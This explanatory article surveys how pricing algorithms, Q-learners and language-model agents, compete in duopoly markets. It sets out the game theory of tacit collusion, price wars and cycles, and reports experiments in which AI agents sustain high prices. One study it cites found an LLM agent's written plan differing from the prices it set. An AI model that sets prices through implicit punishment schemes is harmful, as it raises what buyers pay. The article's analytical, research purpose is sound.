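# How AI agents compete in markets: price wars, retaliation, and when they cooperate or fight

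## Markets with few sellers and the agents that set their prices

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set the price of a good, usually without a person approving each change. It has been common in online retail for a decade. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Older pricing software followed rules that people wrote, but newer programs work out their own rules, and some now run on the same language models that power chatbots. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among the businesses that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

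When two such programs sell against each other, each one's best price depends on what the other does. They may undercut each other, pricing below the rival to take its customers, until little profit remains, or they may settle at high prices. If they can exchange messages, they may agree on a price and then cheat. Economists have analysed the same behaviour in firms run by people since the nineteenth century, and researchers use their models to judge how the software behaves. Nearly all the experiments study a duopoly, a market with two sellers.

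### Price competition

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand proposed a model in which rival firms choose prices and buyers decide how much to buy. In its simplest form, two sellers offer identical goods, have the same cost per unit, and can each serve the whole market. Every buyer sees both prices and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the customers.

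Suppose a unit costs 1 to make and both sellers charge 1.50. A seller that drops to 1.49 gives up one cent per unit and roughly doubles its sales. The rival then has the same reason to drop to 1.48. The undercutting stops only when the price reaches 1, because any further cut means selling at a loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of prices at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. This market has exactly one, in which both sellers charge 1 and earn no profit. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because real markets with two sellers are usually profitable.

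Goods are rarely identical, and buyers have their own tastes, so a seller that cuts its price by a cent wins over only a few of them. Economists often describe such a market with logit demand, a formula in which each seller's share of buyers falls smoothly as its price rises. According to *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the competitive equilibrium price equals cost when goods are identical and lies above cost under logit demand.

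### The standard test market

Most pricing experiments with AI agents use one particular logit duopoly, with numbers that Calvano and colleagues chose. Seller i charges the price p_i and sells the quantity

q_i = exp((a − p_i)/m) / (exp((a − p_1)/m) + exp((a − p_2)/m) + 1)

Here a = 2 is the quality of each product, m = 0.25 measures how much buyers' tastes differ, and each unit costs c = 1 to supply. Each exponential is a score for how attractive an offer is, and a seller's share of potential buyers is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The 1 at the end is the score for buying nothing.

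A seller's profit is (p_i − c) q_i. Under logit demand, a small price rise loses sales at the rate q_i(1 − q_i)/m, so profit peaks where

(p_i − c)(1 − q_i) = m

With equal prices, the solution is p = 1.473. Each seller then serves 47% of potential buyers and earns a profit of 0.223 per period. Neither seller gains by changing its price alone. If one cuts its price by 0.10, its share rises to 57% but its profit falls to 0.213. If it raises its price by 0.10, its profit falls to 0.214. So 1.473 is the competitive price, or Nash price, and it already includes a markup of 47% over cost.

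The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit, as if a single owner ran both. That owner loses a sale only when a customer buys neither product. The same algebra therefore applies with total sales Q in place of one seller's sales, giving (p − c)(1 − Q) = m. The solution is p = 1.925, at which each seller earns 0.337. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that the option to buy nothing keeps the monopoly price finite, because customers who can walk away limit joint profit.

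When nearly everyone buys and the sellers split the market, 1 − q is close to one half, so the competitive markup is close to 2m. As tastes matter less, m shrinks and the price falls towards cost, as in Bertrand's market. *Learned Collusion* (2023), for example, sets m at one sixth, which puts the competitive price at about 1.33. Its agents can't choose a price below 1.40, however, so the competitive outcome in that study is the lowest price allowed. A competitive benchmark therefore depends on both the market and the prices agents can choose.

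Two scales make results comparable. The price index places an average price p between the two benchmarks:

price index = (p − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The profit index does the same for average profit per seller, π:

profit index = (π − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

On both, 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

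The price index and the profit index can differ widely. If both sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.50 but the profit index is already 0.71, because profit rises steeply at first and flattens near the monopoly price. If both charge 2.50, the price index is 2.27 but the profit index is −0.55, because the sellers have driven away so many buyers that they earn less than they would by competing. A very high price index can therefore be a sign of incompetent pricing. Small positive values do not necessarily indicate collusion either. When agents choose from a fixed menu of prices, the exact competitive price may not be on it, and Calvano and colleagues calculate that rounding up to the next available price gives a profit index of about 0.12 without collusion.

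Neither index shows why prices are high. Sellers that fail to find their best price can produce the same index values as sellers that collude, so Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Suppose each seller can choose only between the two benchmark prices. The demand formula gives these profits for one seller in a single period:

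| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Both can work this out, so both charge 1.47 and earn 0.22, although each would have earned 0.34 if both had charged 1.92. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences than if they had kept quiet. Charging the high price counts as cooperating and charging the low one as defecting. Fish and colleagues note that an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma amounts to a duopoly pricing experiment with two possible prices.

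The match is less exact when sellers can choose from a full range of prices. Tran and Yu (2026) report in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that the best one-period reply to a rival charging the monopoly price is 1.66, not the competitive price. A seller that charges 1.66 earns 0.41, and its rival earns 0.20. The competitive price is the best choice only against a rival that also charges it. The conflict is the same, though, because a seller at the monopoly price gains if it alone cuts its price, but both sellers lose if they both cut.

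This determines the price in a market that opens for only one period. In a repeated market, a seller can make its price depend on what its rival charged in the previous period. A seller that cuts its price to earn more now may then lose profit later, and that threat can keep prices high. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Repetition doesn't guarantee high prices, because two sellers that charge 1.47 in every period, whatever happened before, are still in equilibrium. When the discount factor is high enough, theory allows both outcomes and many in between, so experiments are needed to find out which one a given kind of agent reaches.

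Cooperation between sellers harms buyers, although in most writing about AI "cooperation" means something desirable. At the competitive price, 94% of potential buyers in the test market make a purchase. At the monopoly price, only 73% do, and they pay more. The usual measure of buyers' benefit under logit demand, m times the logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula, falls from about 0.72 to 0.33 per potential buyer, a loss of 0.39. The two sellers together gain only 0.23, so the remaining 0.16 is lost to buyers without going to sellers. "Cooperative" and "aggressive" are therefore not terms of praise and blame for a pricing agent, and in this market an agent that undercuts at every chance benefits its customers.

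### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning methods, a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest of these methods, and much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses it. A Q-learner keeps a table in which each row is a state (the situation the agent is in), each column is an action, and each cell holds a running estimate of the long-run value of taking that action in that state.

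In the baseline design of Calvano and colleagues, the actions are 15 evenly spaced prices running from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 states and 3,375 cells. After each period the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (π + δ max Q(s′, a′))

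Here s is the state, a is the price chosen, π is the profit earned and s′ is the state that follows. The maximum runs over all prices a′ the agent could choose next. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α, often 0.15, sets how far new evidence shifts the old estimate.

In an invented example, both sellers have been charging about 1.92, and one of them tries 1.66. The cell for that move holds 6.00. The cut earns 0.41 in that period, but it leads to a state whose best cell holds only 5.00, perhaps because the rival has tended to respond with low prices there. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.00), or about 5.87, so the cut's estimated value falls even though it made money. The table can therefore record that a cut has bad consequences, even though nobody has told the agent about price wars or that it has a rival.

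To fill in the table, the agent has to try prices that look poor. It picks a price at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest value in its current row. ε shrinks over time as exp(−βt). At a typical setting, β = 0.000004, the agent picks at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. Learning is slow because the agent updates only one cell per period and each cell needs many updates.

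Watkins designed Q-learning for a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed, where it finds the best policy under suitable conditions. When two Q-learners compete, that assumption fails because each faces a rival whose behaviour keeps changing. No general theorem guarantees that they will settle into stable behaviour, so researchers run the market many times and check whether they did.

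### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent has no table and, in most experiments, does no learning in the technical sense. It is a general-purpose model that reads a description of the market and its history and writes back a price. Fish and colleagues built the design that later work has copied, using OpenAI's GPT-4. In every period a program sends each seller's model a fresh prompt with the following contents:

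- the goal, in lay terms: to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the cost per unit, and a ceiling above which no customer would buy;
- both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits;
- two text files, one for plans and one for insights, as the agent left them in the previous period.

The model writes its observations, then new versions of the two files, then a price. The program feeds both sellers' prices into the demand formula, adds the results to the history and starts the next period. A run lasts 300 periods. The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the competitor is also software, and the agents can communicate only through their prices. The experimenters also vary the unit of currency, because a model might treat $2 and $20 differently even when costs and demand scale to match. A Q-learner choosing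 from a fixed list of prices does not need this precaution.

A language model has no memory between calls, so the text files serve as its memory. Fish and colleagues tested how much the files matter in a market with a single seller. The agent reached the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs with the files, and in 6 of 12 when the experimenters wiped both files after every period. But the files don't reliably show what the agent does. In one prompt reproduced in the study, the agent's written plan is to stay 0.25 to 0.50 below the competitor, yet both sellers had charged identical prices in the two most recent periods.

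Tran and Yu use a shorter prompt for many of their tests, which shows the model the last 30 periods and one note of at most 60 words. The model replies with a new note and a price. Tran and Yu also train some small language models by reinforcement learning on the profits the models earn, making them a hybrid of the two kinds of agent.

The main practical difference between Q-learners and language models is speed. Q-learners typically need hundreds of thousands of periods before their behaviour settles. As a lone seller, GPT-4 came close to the best price within 100 periods in all three of its qualifying runs. The four other models in that early comparison, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, never settled near that price. Language models also start with whatever they learned from their training text about competitors, discounts and price wars, while a Q-learner's table starts with no information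 about business. The wording of the prompt can change which parts of that knowledge a language model uses.

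## When the threat of punishment can keep prices high

Whether a price cut pays in a repeated market depends on how much the seller gains immediately, how much it loses to later retaliation, and how much it values future profits. Economists worked out this trade-off in the theory of repeated games, mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s, and researchers now judge pricing software against their results.

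### Reverting to the competitive price for good

A strategy in a one-period game is a single move, but in a repeated game (a "supergame" in older papers) it is a sequence of rules, one for each period, and each rule can depend on everything that has happened so far (Rubinstein, 1979, *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*). The simplest strategy that punishes a price cut comes from *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). Each seller charges the high price until someone deviates, and then both charge the competitive price forever. Economists call this a trigger strategy because a single cut sets off the change.

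Write d for the discount factor. Let C be a seller's profit per period at the high price, D its profit in the period when it cuts, and N its profit at the competitive price. A seller that never cuts earns

C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)

A seller that cuts now earns D once and N in every later period:

D + dN + d²N + … = D + dN / (1 − d)

Holding the high price is at least as good when C / (1 − d) ≥ D + dN / (1 − d). Multiplying through by 1 − d and collecting terms gives

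d ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Sellers more patient than this can hold the high price, and less patient ones can't.

In the standard test market, each firm earns C = 0.3375 per period at the monopoly price and N = 0.2229 at the Nash equilibrium price. A firm that makes the most profitable cut, to about 1.66, earns D = 0.4117 in that period. The critical discount factor is therefore (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. At the Q-learners' discount factor of 0.95, a firm that cheats gains 0.0742 from the cut but loses about 2.18 in discounted profit, 29 times as much, if prices then stay at the Nash level permanently.

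Prices below the monopoly level are easier to sustain. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and a seller that makes the most profitable cut, to 1.57, raises its profit only to 0.321. The same formula then gives a threshold of about 0.17. So sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a price well above the competitive level.

The calculation is simpler for identical goods. Suppose n sellers share a joint profit M equally, so that C = M/n. Undercutting by a hair captures nearly all of it, so D = M, and competition leaves N = 0. The condition becomes

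d ≥ (M − M/n) / M = 1 − 1/n

which is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. A seller in a larger group has a smaller share to lose and more customers to take. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, also express the condition as an interest rate, since a seller that can borrow and lend at rate R per period has d = 1/(1 + R). Two sellers can collude at any rate up to 100% per period, and eight at any rate up to about 14%.

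The test market's threshold of 0.39 is lower than the 0.50 for two sellers of identical goods, but differences between products do not always help collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues note that buyers' attachment to a product limits both how much a seller can gain by cheating and how much a price war can hurt it. In the test market, the effect on the gain is larger.

### Shorter and harsher punishments

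Punishment need not last for ever. If the sellers charge the competitive price for T periods and then return to the high price, a cut fails to pay when

D − C ≤ (d + d² + … + d^T)(C − N)

A single period of punishment can keep prices high in the test market only if d is at least 0.0742 / 0.1146, or about 0.65. The minimum falls to 0.45 with two periods and 0.41 with three, close to the 0.39 needed with permanent reversion. Most of the deterrent comes from the first few periods, because sellers near the threshold care little about what happens after that. For a very patient seller with d = 0.95, one period at the competitive price is enough.

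Sellers can also punish a cheat more harshly than by returning to the competitive price, which in the test market still earns the cheat 0.22 per period. Dilip Abreu argued, in a passage reprinted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), that the severity of the punishments firms can credibly threaten limits how far they can collude. In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), Abreu found that the most severe punishment that treats all firms alike has a simple "stick and carrot" form. After a deviation, every firm, including those that did nothing wrong, spends one period in conditions worse than ordinary competition. Then all of them return to collusion. If any firm refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts again.

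Abreu's firms choose quantities, but the idea carries over to the test market. Suppose the punishment is one period in which both sellers charge 0.98, just under cost, and each loses about 0.01. A seller that cheats gains 0.074 from cutting its price but gives up 0.347 in the next period, so cheating becomes unprofitable once d reaches about 0.21. The sellers must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A seller that refused would do best to charge about 1.31 and earn 0.064, which is 0.074 better than taking part, but it would face the punishment again a period later. Refusing therefore also becomes unprofitable at a d of about 0.21. One harsh period can thus deter sellers who are too impatient to be deterred by permanent ordinary competition.

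Making the stick even harsher doesn't help. At a punishment price of 0.90, a d of 0.19 would be enough to deter the original price cut, but sellers would be willing to charge a price that low only if d were at least 0.26. When goods are identical, a stick adds nothing, because returning to pricing at cost already leaves a cheat with zero profit, and rivals can't force a seller's profit below zero if it can decline to sell.

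Abreu (1988) showed that a strategy needs to specify only the path that play should follow and one punishment for each player, which is the worst equilibrium for that player. The punishment starts whenever that player deviates, even from a punishment already under way. The strategy therefore doesn't need a different punishment for every possible offence and history.

### Whether sellers would carry out the threat

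Punishing a cheat usually hurts the punisher. In the test market, a seller that reverts to the competitive price cuts its own profit from 0.34 to 0.22, so a rival might reasonably doubt that it would. The usual reply is to accept only threats that are subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which a seller has cheated. Friedman's trigger strategy passes this test because once the rival charges 1.473 in every period, a seller can do no better than charge 1.473 too. Abreu's stick passes because a seller that fails to punish is punished next. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move and did well in computer tournaments, generally fails. After one cut, two tit-for-tat sellers would take turns undercutting each other, and at the profits in the test market's two-price table, any seller with a d above about 0.14 would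 earn more by ignoring the cut.

Subgame perfection ensures that neither seller would gain by backing out of a punishment alone, but Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, objected that both might want to back out together. After a price cut, the trigger strategy leaves each seller with 0.22 per period when each could have 0.34. If they can talk, one might propose ignoring the cut and keeping the high price, and the other would gain by accepting. A seller that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment, so the high price may be impossible to sustain.

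Farrell and Maskin therefore asked which high prices survive if sellers never carry out a punishment that leaves both worse off than some other course the same equilibrium allows. Such prices often rely on a punishment that benefits the victim. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheat accepts punishment by cooperating while the victim defects. In the two-price version of the test market, the cheat charges 1.92 and earns 0.12 while its rival charges 1.47 and earns 0.37. The rival earns more than it would if collusion resumed, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. Sufficiently patient sellers can sustain full cooperation this way.

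Identical goods are a harder case because, at any fixed price that gives the punisher a profit, the cheat can undercut and take that profit for itself. With fixed prices, only zero-profit competition survives. Farrell and Maskin found that if punishers vary their price at random, sellers can share the whole monopoly profit as long as each gets at least about 0.318 of it, which an equal split between two sellers satisfies. The objection therefore rules out some punishments and some very uneven splits, but much collusion remains possible. It is also strongest where sellers can communicate, because pricing programs that can't send messages have no easy way to propose a fresh start.

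### A known last period

All of these threats require a future in which to carry them out. Suppose two sellers know that their market will close after exactly 300 periods. In period 300 no later punishment is possible, so both charge the competitive price. Both foresee this in period 299, and since a price cut then can't make period 300 any worse, they compete in period 299 too. The same reasoning applies to period 298 and every period before it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call the repeated prisoner's dilemma the classic example, because with a fixed, known end, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period.

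An uncertain end doesn't have this effect. If the market survives each period with probability s, a seller weights next period's profit by sd instead of d. Ivaldi and colleagues obtain this result for sellers that an outside innovator may wipe out at any time. With d = 0.95 and a 1% chance of closure each period, the effective discount factor is still about 0.94. So telling agents in an experiment the number of periods changes what theory predicts, even if nothing else about the market changes.

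Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that people still often cooperate in long games with a known end. They credit David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson with one explanation, which is that players are unsure about their opponent. If there is a small chance that the rival is the kind of player who cooperates until someone cheats, even a selfish player may want to look like that kind for most of the game, and the backward reasoning fails to start. But this explanation makes the theory much less precise. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a theorist can reproduce every outcome the endless game allows by varying the kind of irrationality players suspect, however small the suspicion.

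### Price wars in which nobody cheated

In many markets, unlike those discussed so far, sellers can't see one another's prices because firms negotiate discounts privately. A seller whose sales collapse must then guess whether a rival undercut it or demand fell. The economist George Stigler first raised this problem for hidden prices. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses cartels that police themselves under uncertain demand, but its firms see the market price and not one another's output, as Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out.

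Ivaldi and colleagues work through a version with hidden prices, due to Jean Tirole. Two sellers of identical goods each see only their own price and sales, and with probability u no customers turn up in a given period. Suppose the sellers ignored periods without sales. Each could then undercut the other in secret, and the victim would put its empty order book down to bad luck. So the sellers have to respond to every period without sales by pricing at cost for T periods, even though some of those periods are nobody's fault. With M again the joint profit, the value V of taking part in this scheme satisfies

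V = (1 − u)(M/2 + dV) + u d^(T+1) V

The term after the plus sign is the price war that follows a period without customers. Cheating gains a seller an extra M/2 when there are customers and brings on a war, so it fails to pay when

d(1 − d^T) V ≥ M/2

With d = 0.95 and customers absent in 10% of periods, the shortest war that deters cheating lasts two periods. The sellers are then at war in about one period in six, and they earn about 16% less than they would if they could see each other's prices. If customers are absent in 40% of periods, wars must last six periods and take up about 70% of the time. No seller ever cheats in either case. Each seller knows that its rival has probably done nothing wrong but still goes to war, because cheating would be profitable without the wars.

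A price war in market data therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated or that a cartel collapsed. But this explanation requires hidden information. In the standard test market, demand never changes and each agent sees both prices, so a price war there must have a different cause.

### Why booms tempt sellers to cut

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) describes sellers who can see each other's prices and who learn how strong demand is in each period before they set prices. They are most tempted to undercut each other in booms, because a price cut then wins more customers than it would in a slump, while the punishment comes in later periods, when demand will on average be ordinary.

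Suppose two sellers of identical goods face demand that is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below average. At the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price in a boom gains 1.5 × M/2, where M is now joint profit at average demand, and loses d/(1 − d) × M/2 in discounted future profit. The cut is unprofitable only if d is at least 0.60, compared with 0.50 when demand is steady. Sellers with a d of 0.55 can still collude by charging the monopoly price in slumps and a lower price in booms, chosen so that each earns about 52% of what the monopoly price would bring in a boom. The lower price reduces the gain from undercutting enough that neither seller does it. Rotemberg and Saloner call these episodes price wars, although the low prices aren't retaliation and the sellers in their model never carry out a punishment.

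Green and Porter's model links low prices to unexpectedly weak demand, and Rotemberg and Saloner's links them to strong demand, so evidence might show which fits better. Rotemberg and Saloner examined the American railroad cartel that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. An index of how far members departed from the cartel's prices was highest in 1881, 1884 and 1885, which were also the years the railroads shipped the most grain. That comparison is weak by itself, because low rates would attract traffic whatever caused them. A better measure of demand is how long ice and weather kept the competing lake route closed after April 1, since railroad prices can't affect that. The route was closed for 58 to 69 days in the three years of heavy price-cutting and for 35 to 58 days in the other four. This also suggests that price-cutting accompanied strong demand, but seven years is a small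 sample. Rotemberg and Saloner also cite the American car industry, where competitive pricing fits the boom year of 1955 and collusive pricing fits the years on either side.

### What the theory predicts

Ivaldi and colleagues collect many such results on how each feature of a market changes the critical discount factor. This threshold is 0.50 in their base case, where two sellers offer identical goods and have equal costs. A higher threshold makes collusion harder to sustain.

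| Change from the base case | Critical discount factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n sellers | 1 − 1/n | four sellers: 0.75 |
| Prices stay fixed for T periods | (1/2)^(1/T) | 12 periods: 0.94 |
| Hidden prices, no customers with probability u | 1 / (2(1 − u)) | u = 0.1: 0.56 |
| Demand swings at random by a fraction e | (1 + e) / (2 + e) | e = 0.5: 0.60 |
| A one-period entrant forces price to cost with probability k | 1 / (2 − k) | k = 0.2: 0.56 |
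| Demand grows at rate g per period | 1 / (2(1 + g)) | g = 0.1: 0.45 |

Frequent price changes help sellers collude because a cheat has less time to profit before its rival responds. This depends on how often a seller can change its price, which may be much less often than it makes a sale. If prices change once a year, a seller that values next year's profit at half of this year's is exactly at the threshold for sustaining collusion. If prices change every day, the same seller values tomorrow's profit at 0.998 of today's, well above the threshold. Software that reprices many times a day and reads rivals' prices from their websites therefore removes two traditional obstacles to collusion.

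Unequal costs make collusion harder because the lower-cost seller loses less in a price war. Suppose one seller's unit cost is 1.00, the other's is 1.20, and buyers will pay up to 2.00. In a price war, the lower-cost seller can price just below 1.20 and still earn almost 0.20 per unit, so with equal market shares it colludes only if d is at least 0.625. Giving it a larger share lowers this minimum to about 0.56, but no further, because the other seller's share then becomes small enough to tempt it to undercut.

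So in theory, high prices are easier to sustain when sellers are few and patient, prices change often and are visible, and costs are similar. Each of these predictions assumes that all else is equal, which is rarely true in real markets. For example, the table lists a growing market as favouring collusion, but growth also attracts entrants. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that competition authorities have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion for this reason.

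### What the folk theorem leaves open

Sellers whose discount factor is above the critical level can keep prices high, but that doesn't determine which price they will charge. The general result is the folk theorem. Every player has a floor, the lowest average payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs above the two floors can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. After a deviation, both players keep each other's payoffs low for a set number of periods and then return to the original path. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. With more than two players, the result needs an extra condition to ensure that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

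In the test market, the profit floor is close to zero because a rival can price far below cost. Patient sellers can therefore sustain the monopoly price, the competitive price, or an arrangement that gives one of them most of the profit. They can even sustain a price of 1.20, well below the competitive price, where each earns 0.10 and the threat of punishment keeps either from charging more. In a survey of such results, Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when players care enough about the future.

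To choose among these many equilibria, economists usually assume that sellers reach the one that is best for them, as Rotemberg and Saloner do explicitly. The assumption is plausible for executives who have known one another for years, but much less obviously right for two programs that start from blank tables, or for two copies of a language model that have just read a prompt. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory", and argue that the way agents learn selects the outcome.

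Researchers can't always tell from observed prices whether the threat of punishment was keeping prices high. When sellers see each other's prices and demand is steady, they never have to carry out a threat that works, so prices stay high and steady, just as they would if the sellers charged high prices out of habit. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to force one seller to cut its price and measure how the other responds.

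## Undercutting and price wars

When a seller cuts its price and its rival responds with its own cut, the price war that follows can go one of four ways. The sellers may cut prices down to cost, where further cuts would be unprofitable, and stay there. They may cycle, with one seller returning to a high price once prices are near their lowest and the undercutting then starting again. They may keep prices low for a while to punish the initial cut, then restore the old price. Or one seller may accept losses to try to drive the other out, so that it can charge more once it is alone.

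Every kind of price war looks the same in the first few periods. Even later, a price cycle is easy to confuse with a punitive war because prices recover in both. But sellers in a cycle undercut each other whenever prices are high, whereas a punitive war starts only after a seller breaks the pricing pattern.

A price war can be profitable if it drives a rival out. In the standard test market, a lone seller would charge about 1.80 and earn 0.55 per period, compared with 0.22 for each of two competing sellers. A seller that prices at cost gives up 0.22 per period during the war and gains 0.33 per period once its rival has gone, so two periods without the rival make up for three periods of war. But the rival is hard to drive out because some buyers prefer its product, so it can still earn about 0.07 per period against a seller that prices at cost. Most pricing experiments fix the number of sellers,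 so their agents can't drive anyone out.

### How a price cycle works

In the 1920s, the economist Francis Edgeworth described price cycles among sellers with limited capacity. Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, showed that prices may also cycle when each seller can serve the whole market, if sellers take turns setting prices. In their model, two sellers offer identical goods. One can change its price in odd periods and the other in even periods, so each price lasts for two periods. A seller's choice depends only on its rival's current price, so it can't retaliate for the rival's earlier prices.

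Their example is easiest to follow with prices and quantities multiplied by six. The good costs nothing to make, the possible prices are 0 to 6, and the number of buyers is 6 minus the lower price. The cheaper seller serves them all, and sellers with equal prices split them. The monopoly price is 3, which brings in a joint profit of 9. In one equilibrium for very patient sellers, each replies to any price from 1 to 5 by going one lower. A seller facing a price of 0 jumps to 5 with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays at 0. Starting from such a jump by seller A, the market runs as follows:

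| Period | Who moves | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In period 4, B could match A's price of 3 and earn 4.5, but it earns 8 by cutting to 2. Matching would gain it nothing later, because A will undercut anyway. Maskin and Tirole call this mistrust "a self-justifying attitude".

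The final cut to 0 earns nothing, but it leaves A facing a price of 0. To end the war, one seller has to raise its price. That seller earns 14 over the next cycle while its rival earns 16, so each sometimes waits at 0 for the other to go first. Allowing for these delays, the sellers together earn about 4.7 per period, or 52% of the monopoly profit. Maskin and Tirole proved that patient sellers in a symmetric cycle together always earn at least half of the monopoly profit.

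The same market also has an equilibrium in which a price war punishes undercutting. Both sellers charge 3. If one cuts to 2, the other cuts to 1, and from there each seller, on its turn, either stays at 1 or goes back to 3. The seller that cut first gains 3.5 in the first period. Even if it goes back to 3 as soon as it can, it earns nothing for two periods in which it would have earned a total of 9, so the cut is unprofitable. The same sellers in the same market can therefore cycle forever or hold the monopoly price, depending on what each expects of the other.

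When sellers take turns setting prices, it is not an equilibrium for prices to fall to cost and stay there. A seller stuck at cost loses nothing by raising its price, and its rival will then choose a profitable price too. The cycles also don't depend on the model's simplest assumptions. Apparent cycles in petrol prices prompted Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, to search by computer for equilibria in more realistic markets. Noel found cycles with three sellers, with differentiated products and with limited capacity.

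### Early pricing agents

In the late 1990s, researchers at IBM began simulating markets of pricing programs, which they called pricebots. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) studied sellers whose customers could use shopbots, programs that search the internet for the lowest price. *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) reviewed the group's work. Pricebots that simply chose the most profitable price given their rivals' current prices fell into cyclical price wars. They undercut one another until the margin was so thin that one of them earned more by charging a high price to the buyers who never compared prices. The others then undercut that price.

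Another study from Kephart's group at IBM tested five pricing strategies that required anywhere from perfect knowledge to almost none. When buyers cared mainly about price, most of the strategies led to large cyclical price wars. When buyers cared mainly about quality, all five reached the equilibrium that game theory predicted.

Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart gave Q-learning to two sellers that took turns setting prices, in *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2002). The Q-learners earned more than sellers that looked ahead little or not at all, and their price wars shrank or disappeared. So the early pricebots' price wars happened partly because the bots didn't look far enough ahead, and sellers that looked further ahead charged buyers more.

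Timo Klein (2021) tested Q-learners in Maskin and Tirole's market model, in which sellers take turns setting prices. When only a few prices were available, the sellers often settled at one high price. As Klein added more prices, they more often ended in price cycles, with profits still above the competitive level. Buyers can therefore still do badly when prices keep falling, because what they pay depends on the average price over the whole cycle. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, counts Klein's result as a second case of collusion between Q-learners, alongside that of Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers set prices simultaneously.

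Klein's sellers experimented less and less over time. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) analyzes a different game, and its results suggest that Q-learners that never stop experimenting would also cycle in price competition, though it leaves the question open. It also argues that settings chosen for individual profit would be poorly suited to cycles. It therefore treats cycles with high average prices as evidence that the algorithms' designers coordinated their settings, although evidence from Amazon suggests otherwise.

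### Repricing software on Amazon

Amazon puts all offers for a product on one page, and most purchases go through a single panel, the Buy Box, which usually features the cheapest offer. Sellers of the same item therefore compete much as they would in Bertrand's market with identical goods. Many use repricing software, which follows simple rules instead of learning. The seller chooses how far to undercut rivals, a minimum price, and either an undercutting rule, which keeps the price at the minimum once it gets there, or a resetting rule, which raises it back to a maximum.

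*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, by Musolff, uses data from a repricing company to compare prices before and after sellers switched on repricing software. On the first day, the seller's own price fell by about 7% and the Buy Box price hardly moved. Over the next two months, the Buy Box price fell by about 9%. Overall, Musolff estimates that adopting the software lowered the seller's price by 16.93% and the market price by 9.67%, so automation initially made these markets more competitive.

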